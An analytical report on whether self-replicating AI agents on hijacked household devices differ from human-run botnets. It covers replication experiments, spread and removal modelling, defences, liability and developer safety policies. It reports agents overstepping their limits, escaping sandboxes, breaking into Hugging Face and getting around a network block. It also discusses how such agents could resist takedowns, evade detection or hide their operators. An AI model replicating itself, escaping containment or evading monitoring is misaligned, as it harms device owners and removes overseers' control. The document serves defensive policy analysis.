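To test spreading, the researchers built a network of eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud and placed an agent on one of them. The agent had to find another device, transfer files to it, start inference there and repeat. GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help, but didn't do so usefully.

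The benefit of inherited notes varied, and 84 percent was the best result. 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, a Bulgarian newspaper report, gives a range of 61 to 84 percent for copies with the notes and 45 percent for copies without them. According to Engadget, the copies improved at setting up inference, so the figures don't measure how well they learned to break into devices.

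GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, so it had to run on a separate server, from which it installed the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device. Turning off that server would have stopped the worm, as with Mirai. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a well-known study of Mirai, told Engadget that "self-replicating" is something of a misnomer here. He expects a real AI botnet to work more like a dropper, a type of malware that gets onto a device and then installs other code. Most devices would hold only a small coordination program that received instructions from elsewhere in the network.

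The open debugging ports on the devices in Anthropic's test were somewhat realistic, because Kimwolf infected most of its devices through the same kind of port. But Kimwolf's operators first had to find a way past millions of home routers, which was the inventive part of their work. The agents in the test faced no such obstacle and had no rival malware to compete with.

### The critics and the end-of-2026 projection

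Ciaran Martin, who suspected Anthropic of exaggeration, objected that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make", according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). He is right about the television experiment, which involved no spreading. His objection applies less well to the network test, where a model that anyone can download carried out the whole sequence, though only under easy conditions.

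Jessica Ji, the Georgetown analyst, was more sympathetic. She thought that, after three months of revelations about agents' behaviour, it was reasonable to consider AI models spreading by themselves, but she read the study as a hypothetical, not a prediction. Her reading fits most of the study, but not the part that gives a date.

Anthropic projected that a model of up to about 30 billion parameters could reach the level needed for replication by the end of 2026. It based the projection on how quickly small models had been improving on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of general ability. The method is reasonable, because replication mostly uses ordinary computer skills, and Pan and colleagues had found that models with better general scores copied themselves more often. However, small models might match GLM-5.2's general score and still fail at long sequences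 of steps.

No small model had met the projection when Anthropic published it, and the experts Engadget later interviewed still described self-replicating models as a future development. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, would have guessed that they would appear in the summer of 2027. Bailey also expects them to appear, but he calls their form and consequences "a completely open question."

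Speed would also remain a problem even if the projection were met. A model of that size would still need about 15 television boxes and would produce only one token every few seconds, however good its decisions were.

### How fast such an agent could spread

At 0.39 tokens a second, a job that requires 100,000 tokens takes about 71 hours:

$$\frac{100{,}000}{0.39 \times 3{,}600} \approx 71.$$

Anthropic estimates that setting up inference at the speed of the television boxes would take 71 to 150 hours for the Gemma model and 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B. The 150-hour estimate corresponds to about 210,000 tokens. Ordinary malware can start work within seconds on a kind of device its author expected.

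The estimates are probably too low for a real outbreak, because Anthropic's boxes shared one local network, while boxes in 15 different homes would have to pass their results across the internet. If each of 15 transfers added a tenth of a second, a token would take about four seconds and the 71-hour job would take 113 hours. All the boxes would also have to be on at once. If each were available 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be available together only 46 percent of the time, so the agent would need spare boxes and a way to switch to them.

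Slow copying can still produce a large population. If each copy makes another every three days and nobody interferes, one copy becomes just over a million in 60 days, after 20 doublings. The copies would work at the same time, so the elapsed time would be far shorter than the total work. Tom's Hardware calculates that an agent needing 28 hours per device would take around 6,300 agent-years to infect two million devices. That is about right as a total, but about half of the work would fall in the last doubling, which would take no longer than the others.

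Failed attempts would slow the growth. If an agent spent 71 hours on each attempt, whether or not it succeeded, and 45 percent of attempts succeeded, it would need about six and a half days per copy. If notes from earlier copies raised the success rate to 84 percent, it would need about three and a half days, so a worm could spread almost twice as fast without any improvement in the model.

A copy of the Gemma model would also need 15 new boxes instead of one. If the agent spent 71 hours working out how to set up each box, one copy would take over 44 days. A sensible agent would save the commands that worked on the first box and run them as a script on the other 14. But then ordinary malware would do most of the spreading, and the model would be needed only when the script failed. Tom's Hardware considers this kind of hybrid more practical than a worm that runs a model everywhere.

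Real botnets also grow much more slowly than their code can copy itself. Kimwolf appeared in October 2025 and had infected about 2 million devices by early January. Growing that much from a single device would take 21 doublings, or one every four to five days. Its operators seeded it with the older Aisuru botnet, so it presumably started with many devices and doubled less often. The number of devices it could reach probably limited its growth more than copying time did. So an agent that took three days per copy might not grow much more slowly than Kimwolf, if it could find devices equally well.

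However, slow copying would be a serious handicap against other malware. Several botnets now compete for the same television boxes, and a program that infects a box in seconds would often reach it before one that needs days.

### Growth against removal

Such an outbreak would last only if copying outpaced removal, which Qu and colleagues also require of a replicating agent that persists. If the population would double in time $T$ without removals, and removals alone would halve it in time $H$, then after time $t$ an initial $N_0$ copies become

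$$N(t) = N_0 \, 2^{\,t/T \,-\, t/H},$$

so the population grows if $T$ is shorter than $H$.

The clean-up of Mirai gives realistic values for $H$. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* relays Anthropic's figures for internet providers that quarantined infected homes by restricting the customer's connection until the customer dealt with the infection. Quarantine cleared 92 percent of infections in 14 days, compared with 74 percent when nobody notified the customers. If infections disappeared at a constant rate, they halved every 3.8 days with quarantine and every 7.2 days without notification. The table applies both rates to a worm that starts with 100 copies and runs for 60 days.

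| Doubling time without removals | No removals | Removal as without notices | Removal as with quarantine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 days | 105 million | 326,000 | 2,100 |
| 6 days | 102,000 | 320 | 2 |

The worm that doubles every six days grows slowly without quarantine and nearly dies out with it. The worm that doubles every three days grows even with quarantine, though it ends up less than a hundredth as large. To make it shrink, defenders would have to clear a little over 96 percent of infections in two weeks instead of 92 percent.

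These removal rates may be too optimistic for an agent. Mirai ran only in a device's memory, so restarting the device removed it, and restarts probably account for some of the 74 percent. An agent that saved its files to a television box's storage would survive a restart. The 92 percent also applies only where a provider notices the infection and acts. A worm could die out among the customers of providers that act, grow among the customers of those that don't, and then spread back to any device that was still vulnerable.

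On the other hand, the calculation leaves out everything that slows an outbreak as it grows. Suitable devices run out, and a larger outbreak attracts more attention. The table is therefore better for comparing defences than for forecasting how many devices a worm would reach.

### Comparing the two point by point

An agent on hijacked household devices would be weaker than a botnet in some respects and harder to stop in others.

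| | Botnet with human operators | Agent on hijacked household devices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Installs itself in seconds | Needs roughly one to six days to set up inference on cheap boxes |
| Size and visibility | Small program, easy to overlook until it attacks | Gigabytes of weights and constant traffic between devices |
| Need for an operator | People find new ways in, sell access and replace lost servers | None, if the model can do this work itself |
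| Unfamiliar devices | Someone has to adapt the code | The model might adapt it |
| Response to takedown | Operators rebuild unless police catch them | Surviving copies might rebuild, with nobody to arrest |
| Purpose | Usually money | Whatever its builder or its last task gave it |

The large files would make an agent easier to notice, but how much easier depends on the device. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* lists two signs defenders could look for: multi-gigabyte transfers to newly infected devices and unusual traffic between machines that normally have no contact. A television box already receives gigabytes whenever somebody streams a film, so one download might pass unnoticed. Fifteen boxes in strangers' homes exchanging data day and night would be much more conspicuous. An agent could reduce this traffic by working more slowly, but it would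 then spread more slowly too, giving defenders more time to remove it.

The strongest case for treating agents as new is that they can adapt to different devices. Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, but Bailey points out that people had to do some work for each new chip design, at minimum recompiling the code. An AI model could take over that work. Bailey doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated this "in a compelling way", because breaking into the simulated devices was trivial. The Toronto experiment is stronger evidence, since Guan and colleagues' worm had to devise a separate attack for each machine on a varied network. Even so, Bailey expects AI to change who does the work of building botnets and what it costs, without enabling anything that botnets can't already do.

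Bailey also thinks that an AI botnet would have to retrain its model to change its appearance and behaviour as some worms do. This seems too strict, because the Toronto worm rewrote parts of its own program while its weights stayed the same, and an agent can change its attack code in the same way. Bailey's point applies better to the weights file. If every copy carried the same file of several gigabytes, a defender who had identified it once could search other machines for it.

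How well an agent resists a takedown would depend on where its model runs. If a large model on one server directs the rest, as GLM-5.2 did, defenders can shut down that server, leaving the household devices with a model too weak to continue. If the agent uses a stolen access key to send its requests to an AI company, it can run much faster than on television boxes, but the company can cancel the key. In both cases, the agent would have the same weakness as a botnet with a central command server.

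A model divided among many homes has no central server, which is why Anthropic says there would be nothing to shut off. But each device would depend on its peers even more than a Sality device did. A computer infected with Sality still worked after losing contact with the others, whereas a television box that holds a fifteenth of a model can't produce any tokens by itself. Manipulating the lists the boxes use to find each other, as CrowdStrike did with Sality, could therefore stop the agent as well as disconnect the boxes. Agents could keep several routes to one another to prevent this, but this would add traffic.

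A device that could hold a complete and capable model would be the hardest case. Cutting its connections to other copies would not stop the agent, because it wouldn't depend on them for instructions. Defenders would have to clean or disconnect every such device. Today's cheap boxes can't hold a model that good, but a gaming PC or a company server comes much closer, and Palisade's agents have already copied Qwen3.6-27B between servers.

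Better hardware would also be far more useful to an agent. Anthropic estimates that a fleet the size of Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model, using 15 TV boxes for each. Their combined output would equal that of roughly 40 H100s, a common data-centre chip. Five servers with eight H100s each would match that output and run their copies at a useful speed. Household devices would appeal mainly to an agent that couldn't break into a data centre, because their owners rarely update them or check what they are doing.

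Purpose is the hardest point to compare. Kimwolf's operators wanted money, so they had to advertise, take payments and attack the targets that customers chose, all of which left evidence. An agent whose only goal was to keep running might do none of this. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Anthropic's researchers, who imagine a slow "digital slime mold" on poorly secured devices. Such an agent might do little harm for long periods beyond using its hosts' electricity and bandwidth. P2Pinfect spread for about a year with no obvious aim before its operators sent it ransomware and a mining program in 2024, so a network that has done no damage is not necessarily harmless. With an agent, though, investigators would have no operator whose plans they could discover.

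### Where an ordinary botnet is more dangerous

A botnet is much more dangerous than an AI agent for knocking services offline. In November 2025, the combined Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets produced an attack of 31.4 terabits a second that lasted only 35 seconds, according to The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026). If two million devices took part, each had to send only about 16 megabits a second. Sending junk traffic requires many connections but no reasoning, so an AI model running on the same devices would use up their memory and processing power and add almost nothing to the attack.

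A botnet is also more dangerous when the attacker has to act quickly. Its operator can direct every device at a new target within seconds, while an agent that produces one token every two and a half seconds would need over 20 minutes to write a 500-token plan. Most other things criminals did with Kimwolf, such as faking ad clicks and copying websites in bulk, are repetitive too, and a short script does them better than a slow model.

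A botnet operator could get most of the adaptability of an AI worm without copying a model's weights to the machines he infects. He could run a capable model on one rented server, use it to write attacks for unfamiliar devices, and spread those attacks with small, fast malware. But the authorities could still arrest him and seize his server. An agent without an operator would be worse mainly because they could not stop it this way.

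## Whether different defences and rules are needed

The argument for a distinct threat ends with the claim that defences built for human-directed misuse would leave a gap if nobody directed the agent. If there is no such gap, the distinction has little practical importance. Some defences work whoever is behind an attack, some work only if there is a human culprit, and some apply mainly to AI agents.

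### Defences that work against anyone

Once a software maker fixes a flaw and users install the patch, attacks through that flaw fail whether they come from a spy, a botnet or an AI agent, so defenders do not need to identify the attacker. AI also helps defenders find flaws. *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, an article in the opinion newsletter AND Magazine, relays news reports that AI helped uncover two critical flaws in the programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites. US agencies told organisations to patch immediately or take vulnerable systems offline.

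A patch only helps if it is installed, and a cheap television box may never receive one. Since April 2024, manufacturers selling connected consumer devices in the UK have had to avoid shared default passwords and state how long they will provide security updates. Banning shared default passwords blocks the method Mirai used to take over devices, but rules like these don't fix the boxes already in people's homes and are hard to enforce against obscure sellers abroad.

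Fraud checks such as delayed transfers also work as well against an agent as against a gang. None of these defences relies on the model's developer, so using an open-weight model doesn't directly weaken them. An agent might find new flaws faster than people can repair them, but so could a criminal with the same model.

### Defences that need a culprit

Deterrence works by making a crime a bad bargain. In the simplest model, a person who would gain $G$ from a crime refrains if

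$$p \times L > G,$$

where $p$ is the chance of punishment and $L$ is how much the punishment would cost him. Nobody can fine or imprison an agent. Unless its training or instructions make it avoid legal risk, a longer sentence has no effect on what it does.

The threat of punishment can still deter people before they release an agent. Suppose someone expects to receive 50,000 dollars from a self-funding agent that pays him a share of its income. If he has a 2 percent chance of being caught, the punishment has to be worse for him than losing 2.5 million dollars to deter him. Open weights keep the chance of being caught low because he can download a model without opening an account with its developer. Once the agent is running beyond his control, arresting him punishes him for releasing it but doesn't stop it.

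Sanctions forbid people and companies to deal with a named party, and US courts have already considered how they apply to software without an owner. In 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs that mix users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that some of the programs were nobody's property because nobody could alter or control them, so the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The Treasury lifted the sanctions the following year. An agent's wallet can be controlled, since whoever has the key can spend the money, but a court might similarly struggle to decide whose property it was. Legislators could fix this by letting the Treasury list a wallet without naming an owner.

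### Defences aimed at agents

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets out separate safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models. To stop a malicious user, OpenAI can train the model to refuse, watch for misuse, or restrict access to trusted customers. For a misaligned model, it can try to show that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm on its own, reliably follows instructions, or has too few permissions to do damage. Checking customers' identities would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. Out-of-scope actions therefore clearly call for a different remedy from misuse.

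Anthropic blamed its incidents on poor operational security and two faults in its models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The faults were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic now has a system that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment and alerts the people in charge. Outside testers have to use sandboxes without internet access and check whether the tasks they set are possible. Impossible tasks had contributed to the trouble at OpenAI.

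OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes similar changes. OpenAI no longer connects the training environments of its frontier models to the live internet. Its new "Control Room" can cut off the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control is part of the inference system, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch. These precautions take computing power and time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. OpenAI also halted the training of its most capable models for 11 days after an agent got around a network block in September.

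The ability to shut agents down quickly helps only if somebody knows when to use it. In July, OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the attack, so cutting the shutdown time to 35 seconds would have made almost no difference without better detection. Neither monitoring nor shutdown by the developer works on an open-weight model that somebody else is running.

Another proposal is for agents to carry a cryptographic credential, like a number plate, that lets websites check who is responsible for them. Tang and Saadé recommend recording where an agent came from, what it had permission to do and the circumstances it ran in. Investigators could then trace how authority passed from one agent to another. Tang and Saadé also want permission to be revocable when an agent's behaviour changes. But an agent running on downloaded weights could leave out the credential, use a stolen one or pretend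 to be a person. Identification would mostly help websites recognise legitimate agents, though that would leave fewer unidentified ones to investigate.

Checks on who rents computing power would be harder to avoid, because a capable model still needs scarce chips. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud firms verify the identity of their foreign customers. An agent could get around such checks with a stolen account, a less careful provider in another country, or a hijacked gaming PC. The checks would also hinder a human criminal who wanted to run an open-weight model, so they would be useful even if no uncontrolled agent appears.

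### Telling an uncontrolled agent from somebody's tool

Police need to know whether to look for a person behind an attack or only for the machines that carried it out. When Hugging Face shut out its intruders in July, it had a detailed record of what they had done but didn't know whose they were. OpenAI found the connection in its own systems. With an open-weight model, there may be no developer with records to search.

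Investigators could look for other signs of whether a person is directing the agent. New orders from outside point to an operator, and so do pauses for approval during somebody's working hours. If stolen money goes to an exchange and becomes ordinary currency, a person probably receives it, while money spent only on servers is more ambiguous. A captured copy of the agent may contain its original instructions and notes. Investigators could also isolate the copy to see whether it continues to choose targets without receiving messages.

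Passing that last test would prove that the agent can work without an operator, which doesn't mean that it has none. The people behind P2Pinfect waited about a year before giving it anything harmful to do. Suppose that 1 in 100 outbreaks of this kind is truly uncontrolled, and that investigators observe no orders for six months. If they would see this in 95 percent of uncontrolled outbreaks and only 5 percent of the others, the probability that nobody is in charge is

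$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 16\%.$$

The figures are invented, but the calculation shows why even good evidence of silence shouldn't convince anyone while human operators remain far more common.

If investigators believed that nobody was in charge of an agent, police might stop looking for the criminal behind it, and a government might avoid retaliation for an attack it had ordered. Either could encourage that belief by leaving a note in the agent's files about an owner who had died, sending no orders for a while, and using publicly available software. Using such software is easy. AND Magazine relays an FBI alert of 13 November 2026 that hackers are using ARTEX, an open-source framework that automates intrusions. When many people use the same framework, its traces don't identify any of them.

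An attacker who wants money will find the pretence harder to maintain than one who only wants to cause disruption, because he eventually has to collect the money. Tracing payments therefore remains a good way to investigate fraud, but it may not help identify who sabotaged a power company.

### The November 2026 outages

A series of American technology failures in November 2026 showed how readily people suspect AI before they have evidence of an attack. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) lists the failures and the explanations for them.

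| Date | What failed | Reported explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 November | Microsoft 365, including Outlook and Teams | A software bug disabled most of its gateway servers |
| 13 November | Air traffic, with a nationwide ground stop | A router that a contractor had installed was the main suspect |
| 16 November | Transactions at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's iCloud and App Store | A software update |
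| 17 November | The National Security Agency's internal classified network | Routine maintenance |

Airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights on the day of the ground stop. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, suggested that superintelligence was to blame, an idea he got from an unnamed contact in the technology industry. According to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026), the contact's theory was that AI programs which write and repair code had been making changes too fast for older systems. Mullin also said that the failures were unrelated and that he was 98 percent certain there had been no cyberattack. Even the contact's second-hand theory was about software that companies were using on their own systems, not an escaped agent.

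Two better-placed officials gave explanations that overlap with this theory. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that many institutions were patching and upgrading vulnerable old systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). Senator Mark Warner added that AI finds so many flaws that organisations are under pressure to repair them all at once. If they are right, AI contributed to some of the outages by speeding up defensive work. This is plausible in general, but it doesn't show that AI caused any particular failure.

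Mullin was certain partly because there was no suspicious traffic and partly because nobody had claimed responsibility. The lack of suspicious traffic is evidence against any intruder, but the lack of a claim is weaker evidence because an uncontrolled agent would have no reason to make one.

T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that so many random failures were "statistically improbable" and suggested a shared supplier, update or dependency. The probability depends on which failures are counted. If failures of this size happen independently about once a week, a year has a 3 percent chance of containing a week with six or more, but the chance rises to 58 percent if they happen twice a week. After a ground stop, journalists also report smaller failures they would normally ignore, such as an hour-long outage of the National Weather Service's website. Herbert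 Lin of Stanford University considered a common cause very unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, argued that if a small human error can bring down these systems, a deliberate attack would be even easier. That is a reason to make them sturdier whether the next attacker is a person or an agent. The outages also suggest that hurried repairs can do damage, so defenders can't simply patch as fast as possible.

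### Who answers for the damage

When an agent acts outside its scope, whoever was running it is the obvious party to hold liable. Negligence law generally requires people to take reasonable care against harm they could foresee, so earlier warnings like those OpenAI had before July would count against a company.

Responsibility is less clear when one company trained the model, another built the harness and a customer wrote the instructions. Tang and Saadé find only partial guidance in existing law. The law of agency makes people answerable for representatives who act with their authority, but it developed for human representatives, who can also be sued. Product liability covers defective products, but each of the three parties can blame the others for the defect. Contracts bind only the parties who signed them, which usually excludes the victim of a break-in.

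The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly include software. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. However, only individuals can claim compensation under the rules, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law. The rules also exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It is uncertain how this exemption would apply to a company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers for its paid services.

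Abandoning an agent shouldn't free its owner from liability. Many legal systems hold the keeper of a dangerous animal responsible if it escapes, even if he was careful, and legislators could treat the release of a self-copying agent the same way. That wouldn't help the victim if the owner is dead, bankrupt or impossible to find. British motor insurers jointly pay for a body that compensates people injured by untraced drivers. A levy on AI developers or cloud firms could fund a similar body, although careful companies would then pay for the agents of careless ones.

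Holding developers of open-weight models liable for everything strangers do with those models would give victims someone to sue, but it would probably end many open releases, including releases of well-tested models. A narrower rule could hold developers liable for releasing a model without testing whether it could replicate. Such a rule would focus on what developers can do before release, because they can't supervise the copies afterwards.

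### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face would prevent the problem earlier, by not developing fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), they argue that the risks to people grow with the amount of control people give up. An inaccurate model with several tools might choose the wrong one. In a longer task, each mistake can lead to others, and a system free to write any code might override human control altogether.

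They acknowledge that autonomy also has benefits, such as saving time and helping people with disabilities, but they think semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk. They also see no philosophical reason to value an agent's autonomy for its own sake, since AI systems aren't known to have the beliefs and desires that philosophers usually associate with genuine agency.

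The definition is difficult to apply to the incidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents got past their constraints, which included a sandbox and an instruction to use only a certain flaw. They were designed to be semi-autonomous but were in practice fully autonomous for several days. A rule against full autonomy would therefore have to require developers to show that their constraints work, which is much harder than specifying them.

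The main objection is that such a rule would bind only people willing to obey it. Weights for capable models are already public, and somebody will eventually connect them to a harness with no limits. On this view, governments should focus on securing devices, practising recovery and finding infected machines quickly. They would accept that some agents will always be loose, much as they accept that there is always some malware circulating, such as the Sality botnet, which lasted 23 years without bringing down the internet.

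That comparison is only partly reassuring, because Sality couldn't devise new methods without its operators. Hardening also takes years, and the owners of cheap devices have little reason to pay for it. In the meantime, a prohibition would reduce the number of agents that careless companies or hopeful entrepreneurs release. It would also let police act against someone building a self-copying agent before the agent has harmed anyone, while deterrence still works. The two policies conflict mainly if governments use one as an excuse to neglect the other.

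### How companies and the EU classify the risk

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave autonomous replication more prominence in their early safety policies than they do now. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as a single category. In April 2025, the company divided it into three. AI self-improvement remained a tracked category, for which OpenAI sets thresholds and prepares safeguards. The other two, long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long harmful plan without human direction) and autonomous replication and adaptation, became research categories, which require only further study.

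OpenAI explained that the last two did not get the closer scrutiny because it was not yet clear enough how they could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk is "net new" if nobody could have produced the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. Botnets already existed then, which is the obvious reason to doubt that a replicating agent would qualify.

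The definition also makes the category smaller than its name suggests. It covers agents that replicate, gather resources, resist shutdown and commit crimes, whether on instruction or on their own initiative, but only if they do severe harm without using abilities from another tracked category. An agent that spread through advanced hacking would fall under cybersecurity. This may be a sensible way to classify risks, but it means nobody at the company has to study the combined abilities as a single threat.

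OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributes its increased concern to the Hugging Face break-in and its Astra model's hacking ability. In September, the company added a procedure for disclosing misaligned behaviour, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published six reports under it. These changes deal with out-of-scope actions and hacking, but they don't in themselves make replication a tracked category again.

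Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, placed a model at a stricter safety level if it showed certain precursors of autonomous replication. The 2024 version reduced this to a "checkpoint". A critic in the online discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that the company hadn't explained the change. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that the older policy had aimed at "containment", which included stopping a model from copying itself out, while the 2024 version referred only to security against theft by humans.

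The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for replication. Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because one company can't make AI safe if its rivals continue without safeguards. This explains why it stopped promising to meet every threshold alone, but not why replication lacks one. The changes listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, don't restore it. The nearest threshold concerns sabotage, and in the near term Anthropic applies it mostly to models working inside AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors. Two months later, Anthropic researchers warned about models spreading across household devices.

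The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats the two kinds of danger separately. Developers can sign the voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories with the most capable models must assess both loss of control and cyber offence. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the code names self-replication as one possible source. Cyber offence means that a model enables large, sophisticated attacks. A self-copying agent that breaks into computers would have to pass both assessments.

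These duties may miss the models most likely to spread. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Palisade's agents copied a model with 27 billion parameters between servers. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model of that size would reach the threshold only after about 62 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained the earlier Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it would first have to recognise the danger.
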